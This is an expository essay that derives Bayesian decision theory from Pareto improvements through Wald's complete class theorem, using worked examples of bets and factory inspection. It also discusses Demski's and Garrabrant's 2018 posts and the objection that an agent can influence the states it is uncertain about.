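# Deriving Bayesian decision theory from Pareto improvements, and the objection from an agent's influence over outcomes

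## The question and the ideas it needs

Bayesian decision theory is an account of how to choose when the result depends on facts one does not know. The chooser gives a probability to each way the world might be, gives each outcome a number for how good it is, and takes the option with the highest probability-weighted average. One family of defences of this theory starts from a principle that seems weak, which is that one should not choose an option if another would do at least as well however the facts turn out, and better in at least one case. Together with some assumptions about which options are available, this principle implies much of Bayesian decision theory. In 2018 the mathematician Scott Garrabrant objected that such derivations assume the facts do not depend on the person choosing.

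### Three bets

Suppose the world might be in one of two ways, and an agent, meaning whoever does the choosing, is offered a choice of three bets. The first bet, (2,2), pays 2 in either world. The second, (1,10), pays 1 in the first world and 10 in the second. The third, (10,1), pays 10 in the first world and 1 in the second. These numbers come from *Complete Class*, a 2018 post by Abram Demski on the forum LessWrong. The agent takes (2,2). Can anyone fault that choice without assuming how likely each world is?

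It seems not. The option (2,2) is better than (1,10) in the first world and better than (10,1) in the second, so neither alternative is better in both. A cautious person might also like that (2,2) never gives less than 2.

A Bayesian can object to (2,2), but the objection only works on someone who already agrees to weigh the worlds by their probabilities, which is the point in dispute. Let p be the probability of the first world. Then (1,10) averages p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 9p, and (10,1) averages 10p + (1 − p) = 1 + 9p. The averages add up to 11 whatever p is, so at least one of them is always 5.5 or more, while (2,2) averages 2. No value of p therefore makes (2,2) the best bet.

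Demski has a complaint that does not depend on such agreement. The agent could toss a fair coin and take (1,10) on heads and (10,1) on tails. In either world, it would then get 1 or 10 with equal chances, which is 5.5 on average. So the agent can have (5.5, 5.5) in place of (2,2), and this holds without anyone saying how likely the worlds are. The coin does not have to be fair, because any chance of heads between 1/9 and 8/9 gives an average above 2 in both worlds.

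With the coin, though, the agent has an even chance in either world of getting 1, which is less than the guaranteed 2. Whether that matters depends on what the numbers measure.

### States, policies and payoffs

They measure utility, that is, how strongly the agent prefers one outcome to another. A mere ranking of outcomes is not enough, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* has a neat example of why. The chance of rain is 0.6. Carrying an umbrella has utility 5 whatever the weather; leaving it at home has utility 0 in the rain and 10 in the dry. On average, carrying it comes to 5 and leaving it to 4. Now change the three numbers 5, 0 and 10 to 4, 2 and 8. The order of the outcomes is the same as before, yet leaving the umbrella now wins, by 4.4 to 4. So the sizes of the gaps matter, and decision theorists fix them by asking about gambles as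 well as about plain outcomes. (Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, makes no difference to any choice.)

If the payoffs of the three bets are utilities in this sense, they already account for the agent's dislike of risk. Someone who rates three outcomes at 1, 2 and 10 prefers an even chance of the worst or the best to getting the middle one for certain. The argument from the coin therefore assumes probabilities for the coin but not for the two worlds.

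Decision theorists call the two worlds states. A state is one complete way the world might be, as far as the decision is concerned, and the agent does not know which state is actual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines states slightly differently, as "things outside the decision-maker's control" that influence the outcome. This definition assumes that the agent has no control over which state is actual, and Garrabrant questioned that assumption.

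The agent chooses among actions, and it can often learn something, called an observation, before it acts. A policy is a rule for what to do after each possible observation, and the rule may pick the action at random. Abraham Wald's *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950) gives an example from factory inspection. A buyer must accept or reject a lot of manufactured goods without knowing what share is defective. Testing every unit costs too much, so the buyer tests a few and decides based on the results.

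A cut-down version with invented numbers is small enough to write out in full. Say that the lot is either good, with one unit in ten defective, or bad, with half the units defective. The buyer tests a single unit. Accepting a good lot or rejecting a bad one has utility 1, and a mistake has utility 0. With two possible observations and two actions, there are four policies that leave nothing to chance:

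| Policy | Expected utility if the lot is good | Expected utility if the lot is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Always accept | 1 | 0 |
| Always reject | 0 | 1 |
| Accept if the unit is sound, reject if it is defective | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Reject if the unit is sound, accept if it is defective | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Each row is a policy's payoff vector, which lists the policy's expected utility in each state. Each entry averages over the chance that remains once the state is fixed, which here is the random draw, but not over the states themselves. Wald used losses instead of utilities and called the average loss in a given state the risk, so his tables would have the opposite signs.

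A mixture is a policy that chooses at random between other policies. Its payoff vector is the average of theirs, weighted by the probability of choosing each one. For example, a mixture might toss a fair coin to choose between policies with payoff vectors (1,10) and (10,1). A buyer who tosses a coin to choose between "always accept" and "always reject" also follows a mixture, with payoff vector (0.5, 0.5).

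### What a Bayesian does

The example has not yet specified how likely the lot is to be good. A prior is the agent's probability distribution over the states before it observes anything. Given a prior, each policy has a single expected utility, which is the sum of the entries in its payoff vector, each multiplied by the probability of its state. If the buyer thinks good and bad lots are equally likely, the policies in the table have expected utilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.3, in that order, so the buyer should follow the test. A policy is Bayes-optimal if it maximises expected utility under some prior.

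After an observation a Bayesian revises the prior by Bayes' rule. The new probability of a state is its old probability, times the probability that the state gave to the observation, divided by the sum of the same product over all the states:

P(state | observation) = P(state) × P(observation | state) ÷ Σ P(state′) × P(observation | state′)

Suppose the tested unit turns out defective. For a good lot the product is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, and for a bad one it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The probability that the lot is good drops from 1/2 to 0.05/0.30, or 1/6, and the buyer rejects. If the unit had been sound, the probability would have risen to 9/14 and the buyer would have accepted. These choices match the policy that came out best in the table. In a problem like this one, it makes no difference whether the buyer picks a whole policy in advance or waits for the test and then updates.

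Bayesian decision theory is the claim that a rational agent acts as if it maximised expected utility under one prior and updated that prior by Bayes' rule. The encyclopedia article *Decision Theory* stresses that such an agent need not think of itself as maximising anything, or even have the concept of expected utility. The standard applies to the agent's choices, however it reached them, so it is no objection that hardly anybody calculates expected utilities. The theory allows any prior, as long as a single one fits everything the agent does.

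### Pareto improvements, among people and among states

Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it leaves nobody worse off and at least one person better off. We can treat the three bets as three ways of sharing something between Ann and Ben, with Ann's utility written first. Moving from (2,2) to (1,10) is not a Pareto improvement, because it makes Ann worse off. But if Ann and Ben agree to toss a fair coin between (1,10) and (10,1), each person's expected utility rises from 2 to 5.5, which is a Pareto improvement.

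A Pareto improvement across states is likewise a change of policy that makes no entry of the payoff vector worse and at least one better. Decision theorists usually call this dominance, but Demski prefers the economists' term because he considers the two ideas "exactly parallel". He observes that his proofs require only that each column have its own ranking of the options, so the columns can stand for people as well as states of the world.

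Uncertainty and fairness are still separate subjects. Ann and Ben both exist and have to live with the result, but only one of the two worlds is actual. A weight on Ann's utility expresses how much she counts in the decision, while a weight on the first world expresses how likely it is. Demski similarly warns that two ideas can follow from the same kind of argument without being the same thing.

A policy is undominated, or admissible, if no available policy is a Pareto improvement over it. Whether a policy is undominated therefore depends on which policies are available. For example, (2,2) is undominated if the agent must pick one of the three bets outright, but dominated if the agent may also toss a coin to choose. In the buyer's table, the perverse policy, which rejects after a sound unit and accepts after a defective one, is dominated by its opposite. Both score 0.5 if the lot is bad,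 but the opposite scores 0.9 against 0.1 if the lot is good. The other three policies are undominated, even when mixtures are allowed. They include "always accept", which ignores the test, because no other policy is certain to be right about a good lot. An undominated policy can thus still be a poor one by most people's standards.

### The two halves of the question

Must an agent that never passes up a Pareto improvement behave like a Bayesian? If so, does this still hold when the uncertain facts depend on the agent?

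Wald (1947), in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, showed that under weak conditions any procedure that is not Bayes-optimal under any prior has a Bayes-optimal alternative whose risk is no greater in any state. Such results are called complete class theorems, after a concept that Wald credits to the statistician Erich Lehmann. Wald wrote that in many statistical problems one cannot assume that a prior exists, and that where one does exist the experimenter usually does not know it. He was interested in Bayes-optimal procedures mainly because they appeared in his theorems. The economist John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, derived a counterpart with people in place of states, in which a group that respects its members' shared preferences maximises a weighted sum of their utilities.

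In July 2018, Demski presented the two results together and offered Wald's as the best foundation for Bayesian decision theory. He was dissatisfied with the better-known arguments. In a Dutch book argument, a bookmaker sells an agent with inconsistent probabilities a set of bets that together are certain to lose money. In a money-pump argument, an agent that prefers strawberry to chocolate, chocolate to vanilla and vanilla to strawberry pays a little for each swap and never stops swapping. Both arguments describe an agent being exploited in a made-up situation, and Demski doubted that such stories give anyone a reason to decide differently in real life. With a Pareto improvement, the critic points out the mistake by "helping the irrational agent", offering it a policy that serves it better whatever the world is like.

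The other half of the question concerns influence, meaning any dependence of an uncertain fact on the agent's beliefs, actions or policy. Wald's model excludes influence, because the experimenter chooses the policy but cannot choose the state, which Wald describes as the choice of Nature. But suppose that whoever offers the three bets can see which one the agent ends up holding, even after a coin toss, and can then choose the world. They put holders of (1,10) in the first world and holders of (10,1) in the second, so both collect 1, as does the agent who tossed the coin. The cautious agent who took (2,2) collects 2. The argument for the coin still calculates the payoffs in each world correctly, but following its advice now leaves the agent with less than taking (2,2) would.

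On 10 July 2018, one day before Demski's post, Garrabrant wrote in a post that the usual justifications of Bayesian probability assume that believing something has no effect on whether it is true. Demski discussed this in the comments under his own post, where a reader called cousin_it had suggested that both men made too much of probabilities, and that an agent could do without them and simply have preferences over combinations of what happens in all the possible worlds. Demski answered that this would not settle the issue, since one would still be defending the result by appeal to Pareto improvements. He summarised Garrabrant's claim as being that "Pareto-type arguments won't apply if you correctly take into account" the control that one has over certain things, and added, "I'm not sure if that makes any sense". He thought the answer depended on whether the complete class theorem can be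 made to work in a logical setting where sentences may refer to themselves. He also mentioned another of Garrabrant's ideas, about bargainers who turn down some Pareto improvements so that others cannot exploit them, and thought it might lead to a decision theory that is not Bayesian.

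## The complete class theorem: Pareto improvements across possible states

An agent's influence over the facts may undermine the complete class theorem, depending on what the theorem assumes. The surest way to identify those assumptions is to go through the proof. Wald's proofs are long and technical because they cover a very wide range of statistical problems. The proof is much shorter with finitely many states, observations and actions, and with only two states we can draw most of it.

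### The statement

Suppose the agent can mix its policies however it likes. In the finite case the theorem then has two halves:

- If a policy is Bayes-optimal under a positive prior, meaning a prior that gives every state a probability above zero, it is undominated.
- If a policy is undominated, it is Bayes-optimal under some positive prior.

So the undominated policies are exactly the ones that a Bayesian with a positive prior could choose.

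The theorem takes its name from Wald's definition of a complete class. A class of policies is complete if every policy outside it has a Pareto improvement inside it. In the finite case, the undominated policies form a complete class. To see this, take any dominated policy and consider the attainable payoff vectors that are at least as good as its own in every state. Pick the one with the largest sum of entries. Any Pareto improvement on that vector would also be at least as good as the original in every state but would have a larger sum, which contradicts the choice of vector. Every dominated policy therefore has a Pareto improvement that is itself undominated.

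Outside the finite case, there may be no undominated policy to switch to. Duanmu and Roy (2016), in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk*, give an example with a single state, in which the agent names a number above 0 and no greater than 1 and loses that amount. Every policy is dominated, because the agent would always lose less by naming half as much.

Every complete class contains all the undominated policies, so if the undominated policies themselves form a complete class, it is the smallest one. In *Characterization of the Minimal Complete Class of Decision Functions*, Wald and Wolfowitz (1951) studied this class for problems with finitely many states and decisions.

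### From a positive prior to an undominated policy

This is the easy half of the theorem. If v(s) is a policy's expected utility in state s and p(s) is the prior probability of that state, then the policy's overall expected utility is Σ p(s)v(s), summed over all states.

Suppose the policy is Bayes-optimal under p, but some other policy, with payoffs v′(s), is a Pareto improvement over it. Then v′(s) − v(s) is never negative, and it is above zero in at least one state. Since every p(s) is above zero too,

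Σ p(s)v′(s) − Σ p(s)v(s) = Σ p(s)[v′(s) − v(s)] > 0.

The other policy thus has a higher expected utility under p, which contradicts the assumption that the first one was Bayes-optimal.

The argument fails if the prior gives some state a probability of zero. An agent that is certain of the first world can maximise its expected utility by choosing a bet worth (10,0) over one worth (10,1), even though (10,1) dominates (10,0). But Wald observed that if all the policies that are optimal under a prior have the same payoffs as each other in every state, then they are undominated, even if the prior gives some states zero probability. For example, the buyer of the factory lot who is certain that the lot is bad has only one optimal policy, "always reject", and no policy dominates it.

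### From an undominated policy to a prior

In the other direction, we start with an undominated policy and no probabilities for the states, and have to construct a prior under which the policy maximizes expected utility.

First, we can treat each payoff vector as a point with one coordinate for each state, so with two states the points lie in a plane. If the agent follows one policy with probability t and another with probability 1 − t, its expected payoff in each state s is tv(s) + (1 − t)v′(s), where v and v′ are the two policies' payoff vectors. As t goes from 0 to 1, this point moves in a straight line from v′ to v. The set of attainable points is therefore convex, meaning that it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points.

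In the finite case, with k actions and m observations, there are only kᵐ deterministic policies, and every other policy has the same payoffs as some mixture of these. The attainable set is therefore a polytope, a flat-sided figure with finitely many corners. For the buyer, it is a parallelogram with corners at (1,0), (0.9,0.5), (0,1) and (0.1,0.5), where the first coordinate is the payoff for a good lot.

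Next, let v be the payoff vector of an undominated policy, and let U be the set of all points that are higher than v in every coordinate, attainable or not. With two states, U is the region above and to the right of v. U is also convex. No attainable point lies in U, because a policy with that payoff vector would be a Pareto improvement on the undominated policy.

We now have two convex sets with no point in common, so a hyperplane (a line if there are two coordinates, a plane if there are three, and so on) can separate them, by a standard theorem of geometry. To see why, we first slide U slightly away from v to leave a gap. We then find the attainable point and the point of U that are closest to each other, and draw the hyperplane that bisects the segment between them at right angles. If the attainable set reached across this hyperplane, it would also contain the segment from its closest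 point to the point on the far side, because it is convex. The first part of that segment would be nearer to U than the closest point, which is a contradiction. The same reasoning applies to U. As we slide U back into place, the hyperplane moves to a limiting position that passes through v.

In symbols, there are weights w(s), not all zero, and a number c such that

Σ w(s)a(s) ≤ c for every attainable vector a, and Σ w(s)u(s) ≥ c for every u in U.

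The weights are the components of the hyperplane's normal vector, which is perpendicular to it. To turn them into probabilities, we first show that none is negative. If w(s) were negative for some state s, we could raise u(s) indefinitely without leaving U, and the weighted sum would eventually fall below c. Every attainable vector has a weighted sum of at most c, and v is attainable, so v's weighted sum is at most c. It is also at least c, because U contains points arbitrarily close to v. So v's weighted sum is exactly c, and no attainable vector has a larger one.

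Finally, divide each weight by the total of all the weights. The results are non-negative and add up to one, so they form a prior p, and

Σ p(s)a(s) ≤ Σ p(s)v(s) for every attainable vector a.

The policy is therefore Bayes-optimal under p. Apart from the description of the polytope, this argument assumes only finitely many states and a convex attainable set. But it allows some probabilities to be zero, so it does not yet establish the second half of the theorem, in which the prior is positive.

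### The three bets and the buyer

For the three bets (2,2), (1,10) and (10,1), the attainable set is a triangle. The bet (2,2) is open to two criticisms: no probability p of the first world makes it the best bet, and a coin toss between the other two beats it in both worlds. Only the first criticism uses probabilities for the worlds, but according to the theorem, no prior makes an option best exactly when some mixture beats it in every world.

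The undominated points lie on the side of the triangle from (1,10) to (10,1), where the two coordinates add up to 11. A vector perpendicular to this side has equal coordinates, so scaling it to sum to 1 gives each world a probability of 1/2. Under that prior, (1,10), (10,1) and every mixture of them have the same expected score, 5.5. An agent that tosses a coin is therefore Bayes-optimal, but only under this prior. The bet (1,10) is optimal for any p up to 1/2, because it is a corner of the triangle and many lines can pass through a corner without cutting into the triangle.

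A safe bet can be Bayes-optimal if it pays enough. If it paid (6,6) instead of (2,2), no mixture of the other two would dominate it. It would be a corner of the attainable set and Bayes-optimal whenever the first world had a probability between 4/9 and 5/9. At 4/9, (1,10) averages 4/9 + 50/9 = 6, the same as the safe bet.

A very cautious agent might choose the policy with the best expected payoff in the worst state. Even this agent would reject (2,2) if it could toss a fair coin to choose between (1,10) and (10,1), because the coin gives an expected payoff of 5.5 in both worlds. Wald showed that, under fairly general conditions, policies chosen by this worst-case rule are also Bayes-optimal. They are optimal under what he calls a least favourable prior, which makes the agent's best achievable expected payoff as low as possible. Here that prior gives each world probability 1/2. If p is the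 probability of the first world, (1,10) and (10,1) average 10 − 9p and 1 + 9p, and the larger of these is smallest when they are equal.

The undominated points in the buyer's parallelogram lie on two sides, one from "always accept" at (1,0) to "follow the test" at (0.9,0.5), and one from there to "always reject" at (0,1). The normal to the first side corresponds to a probability of 5/6 that the lot is good, and the normal to the second corresponds to 5/14. So the buyer should always accept if the probability is above 5/6, always reject if it is below 5/14, and follow the test in between. These thresholds agree with Bayes' rule, since a buyer who starts at 5/6 and finds a defective unit ends up at 1/2, and so does one who starts at 5/14 and finds a sound unit.

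### Why a prior may have to rule a state out

Demski originally claimed that the separating hyperplane always produces a positive prior. A reader called jessicata replied with a counterexample. Someone is about to toss a coin, and the agent has to announce a probability q that it will land heads. The penalty is the squared error, so the agent loses q² if the coin lands tails and (1 − q)² if it lands heads. (The comment has these two formulas the wrong way round.)

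Always announcing 0 is undominated, because it loses nothing if the coin lands tails, and any other forecast, or any mixture that sometimes makes another forecast, loses something then. If the agent's own probability for heads is h, announcing q has an expected loss of (1 − h)q² + h(1 − q)², which is smallest when q = h. Announcing 0 is therefore optimal only if h is 0, which means that the agent has ruled heads out.

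An agent that changes its forecast from 0 to 0.01 loses 0.0001 if the coin lands tails and gains 0.0199, or 199 times as much, if it lands heads. With a forecast of 0.001, the gain is 1,999 times the loss. This ratio grows without limit as the forecast approaches 0, so an agent that gives heads any probability above zero will prefer some positive forecast to 0. In the drawing, the attainable set has a curved edge, and the only line that separates it from the better points at the forecast of 0 is parallel to one of the axes. jessicata had asked about this possibility. Demski agreed that he had assumed a strict inequality where the geometry supports only a weak one, and he edited his post.

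The edited version is also flawed, because it equates being undominated with being Bayes-optimal under some prior. As the bet worth (10,0) shows, a prior that assigns zero probability to a state can favour a dominated policy. Demski suspected that his original claim was true for finitely many actions but did not know how to prove it. It is true if there are also finitely many observations. Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser (2021), in *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals*, quote it as an established result: if there are finitely many states and every available policy is a mixture of policies from some finite list, then each undominated policy is Bayes-optimal under a positive prior.

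The forecasting problem shows why finiteness helps. Suppose the agent may announce only whole percentages. The best trade available from a forecast of 0 is now at 199 to 1, so announcing 0 is optimal for any prior h up to 1/200, including positive ones.

The general proof uses the same idea. Let C be the set of all positive multiples of the directions in which the agent can move from the undominated vector v by changing its policy. Let D be the set of pure gains, meaning directions with no negative entry, scaled so that their entries add up to one. Both sets are convex, and they have no point in common because a direction in both would give a Pareto improvement on v.

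The attainable set has finitely many corners, so finitely many directions generate C. A set generated in this way is closed, which means that it contains every direction that its members approach. Since D is closed and bounded, there is a real gap between the two sets, and a hyperplane fits strictly inside the gap. Its weights satisfy

Σ w(s)d(s) ≤ 0 for every d in C, and Σ w(s)d(s) > 0 for every d in D.

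For every state s, D includes a gain of 1 in s with no change in any other state. The weighted sum of this member is w(s), so w(s) is positive. Scaling the weights to add up to one gives a positive prior that fits the policy, which completes the proof.

With unrestricted forecasts, this last argument fails because C is not closed. The possible moves away from 0 get arbitrarily close to a gain in the heads state with no loss in the other state, but never reach it, which leaves no gap for the hyperplane to pass through. The theorem's restriction to finitely many actions therefore matters. *Statistical Inference Lecture Four* (Shaw, 2019) states the equivalence for finitely many states and observations and does not mention actions. The forecasting problem meets those conditions, since it has two states and nothing to observe.

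The same problem can arise when there are infinitely many possible observations. Suppose the buyer measures the lot with an instrument whose readings follow a bell curve with variance 1, centred on 0 for a good lot and on 1 for a bad lot. Wald showed that a Bayesian choosing between two hypotheses, with equal losses for the two mistakes, compares how probable each makes the data. Here the buyer rejects when the ratio of those probabilities, bad to good, is greater than the prior probability of good divided by that of bad. For a reading x the ratio is e^(x − 1/2), which exceeds any given number if x is large enough. So a buyer who gives a bad lot any chance will reject after some readings. But "always accept" is undominated, because every policy that sometimes rejects does worse on a good lot.

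### Infinitely many states

Many statistical problems have infinitely many states, for instance when the unknown is a length or a temperature. Demski restricted his post to the finite case and conceded that the justification for Bayesianism is weaker in the infinite case.

The standard example is an agent estimating an unknown quantity, which could be any real number, from a single measurement. The measurement error is normally distributed with a variance of 1, and the loss is the squared error of the estimate. If the agent uses the measurement itself as its estimate, its expected loss is 1 whatever the true value is. Duanmu and Roy note that this policy is undominated but not Bayes-optimal under any prior.

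It comes very close, however. Suppose the agent has a bell-shaped prior centred on 0 with variance K. The best estimate is then Kx/(K + 1), which pulls the reading towards 0, and its expected loss is K/(K + 1). Taking the reading at face value has an expected loss that is higher by 1/(K + 1). With K = 99, the best estimate is 0.99x and the difference in expected loss is 0.01. A wide enough prior makes this difference as small as one likes. Wald would call the obvious policy a Bayes solution "in the wide sense", meaning that its shortfall from the best possible result shrinks to zero along some sequence of priors.

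Wald proved in 1950 that, under broad assumptions, the policies that are Bayes-optimal in this wide sense form a complete class relative to the policies whose risk is bounded. With one further assumption, he could replace the wide sense with the ordinary one. His proof differs from the hyperplane argument. He starts with a policy that is not Bayes-optimal even in the wide sense, and measures every policy's payoffs relative to it, so that it scores zero in every state. He then picks the policy whose worst score across states is highest. That score is at least zero, because the original policy was available, so the new policy does at least as well as the original in every state. Wald had already shown that a policy chosen this way is Bayes-optimal in the wide sense. The original is not, so their payoffs must differ in some state, where the new policy does better.

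Another approach uses a single prior but allows it to be improper, meaning that its total weight is infinite. For example, the reading x is the best estimate under a prior spread evenly over the whole number line. Duanmu and Roy trace this idea to the statistician Jerome Sacks, and they point out that it falls outside ordinary Bayesian theory because a prior with infinite total weight is not a probability distribution.

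With infinitely many states, both directions of the theorem need care, because an undominated policy may fit no prior and a limit of Bayes-optimal policies may be dominated. To see how the second can happen, suppose the agent has to estimate several unrelated quantities at once, each from its own reading, and its loss is the total squared error. Taking every reading at face value is a limit of Bayes-optimal policies. But Charles Stein showed that with three or more quantities, some other policy has a smaller expected loss whatever the true values are. Johnstone (2019), in *Larry Brown's Work on Admissibility*, credits Brown with showing that this holds generally in three or more dimensions for invariant estimators, such as those that shift along with the data.

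Duanmu and colleagues restore the link by enlarging the number system to include infinitesimals, which are positive numbers smaller than every ordinary positive number. Mathematical logic makes these numbers rigorous. If the agent can mix policies, every undominated policy is Bayes-optimal under a prior that gives each state a positive, possibly infinitesimal, probability. The theorem needs no assumptions about the states, observations or actions beyond some background conditions that keep the expected losses finite. The proof extends the polytope result to infinite collections that satisfy the same logical rules as finite ones.

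In the forecasting problem, for example, let the probability of heads be an infinitesimal ε. Moving from a forecast of 0 to an ordinary forecast q > 0 increases the expected loss by (1 − ε)q² and reduces it by ε(2q − q²). The increase is within an infinitesimal of the ordinary positive number q², while the reduction is infinitesimal, so the agent should stay at 0. A forecast of ε would do better still, so the theorem compares the policy only with ordinary policies. This restriction is reasonable because nobody can announce an infinitesimal forecast, but it makes the result a little weaker than the finite theorem, in which the policy does at least as well under the prior as any other policy.

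### The premises

Finiteness is a mathematical condition, and these results show what it costs to relax it. The argument from Pareto improvements to Bayesian choice also depends on six premises of a different kind:

1. Within each state, the agent's utilities form a scale on which the sizes of differences have a meaning. The proof does not require a common scale across states.
2. The agent can mix its policies freely, with any probabilities and at no cost. Without mixing, (2,2) is an undominated bet that fits no prior.
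3. The payoff of a mixture is the average of the payoffs of its parts, in every state. This premise is what makes the attainable set convex, and it can fail if someone reacts to the mixing itself.
4. Every policy has a definite payoff in every state. Otherwise there would be no point to plot.
5. The states do not respond to the policy. A change of policy changes the payoff within a state, but it does not change which state is actual or how likely each state is.
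6. An agent ought to take a Pareto improvement if one is available.

Premise 5 is easy to miss because it is not a step in the proof. The proof relies on it whenever it uses the same p(s) for two different policies, as it does when comparing v with v′. If the probabilities changed with the policy, a policy could do better in every state and still do worse overall, by making the bad states more likely. The mathematics does not use Premise 6. The theorem describes which policies are undominated, and Premise 6 is needed to conclude that an agent should follow one of them.

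Premise 3 also uses probabilities, for the coin and for the observations, and Demski thought it strange for a justification of probabilistic reasoning to start with them. He removed the probabilities of observations by describing the states in more detail, so that each state determines what the agent will observe. For example, a state in which the temperature is zero and the thermometer probably shows zero becomes two states, one in which the thermometer shows zero and one in which it wrongly shows one.

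The coin is harder to deal with. Demski first used John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem, which derives a utility scale from preferences among gambles, but jessicata pointed out that such preferences already involve probabilities. Demski responded by putting the coin into the states too, splitting each state into one where the coin lands heads and one where it lands tails. A mixture is then just a policy whose action depends on how the coin lands.

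This also explains part of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory. One of their axioms, called independence, implies that if an agent prefers A to B, it should prefer "A on heads, C on tails" to "B on heads, C on tails". If the state includes how the coin lands, an agent that chose the second gamble could switch to the first and be better off in every state where the coin lands heads and no worse off where it lands tails. So the axiom follows from taking Pareto improvements. Demski only sketched the remaining step, from preferences to numerical utilities, using a theorem by the mathematician Marcus Pivato, and had yet to write a full version. Because his approach makes the coin part of the state, premise 5 also requires that how the coin lands not depend on the agent's policy.

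## How much of Bayesianism the theorem supports

The complete class theorem has two better-known alternatives, both of which rely on an imagined opponent. In a Dutch book argument, a bookmaker exploits inconsistent probabilities, and in a money-pump argument, a trader exploits inconsistent preferences. For example, if an agent assigns a probability of 0.6 to both rain and dry weather, a bookmaker can sell it a ticket worth a dollar if it rains and another worth a dollar if it doesn't, for 60 cents each. The agent then pays $1.20 and is certain to get back only $1.

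### Correcting an agent by helping it

Demski grants that Dutch book and money-pump arguments have practical uses. Talk of bets may persuade someone to express beliefs as probabilities in the first place, and a person who keeps cycling between ice cream flavours really does end up with no ice cream. But he objects that Dutch book arguments treat belief as willingness to bet, and money-pump arguments treat preference as willingness to pay, which are not quite the same things. He had derived all of decision theory from these two arguments in an earlier post, but found the result unsatisfying.

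We can use the complete class theorem to detect the same kind of inconsistency without a bookmaker. Suppose the buyer from the earlier example has two lots from one factory, either both good or both bad, and accepts one and rejects the other whatever the tests show. Each choice is undominated on its own, but together they are worth 1 whether the lots are good or bad. Following the test on both lots is worth 1.8 if they are good and 1 if they are bad. The buyer has been acting as if the probability of good lots were at least 5/6 in one decision and at most 5/14 in the other. A critic can point this out by recommending that the buyer follow the test on both lots, which would benefit the buyer.

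This advantage also limits the complete class theorem to the decisions the agent faces, whereas a Dutch book argument covers every probability the agent has, because a bookmaker can offer a bet on anything. A buyer with a single lot who always accepts could assign any probability from 5/6 upwards, or not assign one at all. So the theorem requires consistency only where several of the agent's choices depend on the same uncertain facts.

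### A prior that fits afterwards

A reader of Demski's post objected that the theorem shows how to rationalise a good outcome, "not that it can be generated in this way". The reader's example was Nash bargaining, a rule for dividing gains between parties. It always leads to an undominated outcome, so some weights on the parties' utilities will fit the result, but the rule does not start from those weights. The reader thought the same criticism applied to Bayesianism. Demski replied that he basically agreed, and wanted to know what alternative to Bayesian decision theory the analogy would suggest.

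The prior that fits an agent's choices depends on the bets as much as on the agent. For example, the cautious agent that looks for the best worst case tosses a coin between (1,10) and (10,1). This is worth 5.5 in either world and fits only the prior that gives each world a probability of 1/2. If the second bet becomes (19,1), the agent takes (1,10) with probability 2/3, which is worth 7 in either world, and the only prior that fits gives the first world a probability of 1/3. But a larger prize in the first world is no reason to think that world less likely.

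If the agent faces both choices, and the same world determines both outcomes, deciding them separately is worth 5.5 + 7 = 12.5 in either world. The agent does better if it applies its cautious rule to the two choices together. It then takes (1,10) with certainty in the original choice, and in the other takes (1,10) with probability 1/3 and (19,1) with probability 2/3. This policy is worth 14 in either world and is undominated. So an agent can satisfy the theorem by reasoning only about worst cases, provided it considers its whole policy at once.

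Bayesians usually claim only that a rational agent acts as if it had a prior, and the objection does not refute that claim. It does weaken the case for Bayesian calculation as a method, because you have to know the policy before you can work out which prior fits it.

### Any prior will do

The theorem does not favour one prior over another. Suppose the states are the 1,024 possible results of ten coin tosses, and an agent that has seen nine heads in a row must predict the last toss. Predicting heads is right in one of the two remaining states, and predicting tails is right in the other. Neither is a Pareto improvement on the other, so the theorem allows the agent to expect the future to be unlike the past, for example by having a prior under which every head makes it more confident of tails.

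Demski accepts that the argument supports only "some" prior. He adds that realistic agents have further reasons to favour priors that spread probability widely. It seems fair to leave the choice of prior to those reasons, but they need an argument of their own, because they do not follow from taking Pareto improvements.

The theorem has more to offer on what an agent should do with its prior once it has observed something. It does not mention Bayes' rule, but it ranks whole policies, and in ordinary cases updating falls out of the ranking. Write u(s, a) for the utility of action a in state s, and π(o) for what policy π does after observation o. The policy's expected utility is

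Σ over o of [ Σ over s of p(s) × P(o | s) × u(s, π(o)) ].

The part in brackets depends only on what the agent does after that one observation, so the agent can find the best policy by choosing the best action for each observation separately. The weights p(s) × P(o | s) are the updated probabilities from Bayes' rule multiplied by the overall probability of the observation. That overall probability is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect which action is best.

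For example, if good and bad lots are equally likely, accepting after a sound unit contributes 0.45 to the buyer's expected utility and rejecting contributes 0.25. After a defective unit, accepting contributes 0.05 and rejecting contributes 0.25. Adding the larger contribution from each case gives 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.7, the expected utility of following the test.

The calculation works only if the agent's action after one observation doesn't affect its payoffs after another. If the price of a sound lot depended on what the buyer would have done with a defective unit, the sum would not split up this way. The best policy might then require the buyer to act against its updated probabilities.

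### Where the utilities and the coin come from

Demski only briefly sketches a way to avoid assuming utilities and a coin from the start. The sketch puts the coin flips inside the states and uses Pivato's theorem to derive the utilities. That theorem does not need the axiom of continuity, which rules out one outcome being infinitely better than another, so some of the utilities might be infinite.

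The three bets show where the sketch needs filling in. Putting the coin inside the two worlds gives four states:

| Policy | First world, heads | First world, tails | Second world, heads | Second world, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take (2,2) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Take (1,10) on heads, (10,1) on tails | 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 |

The coin-tossing policy is no longer a Pareto improvement, because it is worse in two of the four states. The original argument works only if the agent gives heads and tails equal weight. Almost everyone would do this for a fair coin, but it is an assumption about likelihood, or something that plays the same role. A full version of the argument would have to state it.

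### Agents that cannot compare everything

Even a bare ranking assumes that the agent can compare any two options. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley (2023) relies on this point to object to an argument about advanced AI, which Bales also examines in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*. According to that argument, any agent that does not maximise expected utility can be exploited through trades that lead to a guaranteed loss, and sophisticated systems are unlikely to be exploitable, so they will probably maximise expected utility. People often cite "coherence theorems" to support the claim about exploitation, but Thornley says that no theorem establishes it.

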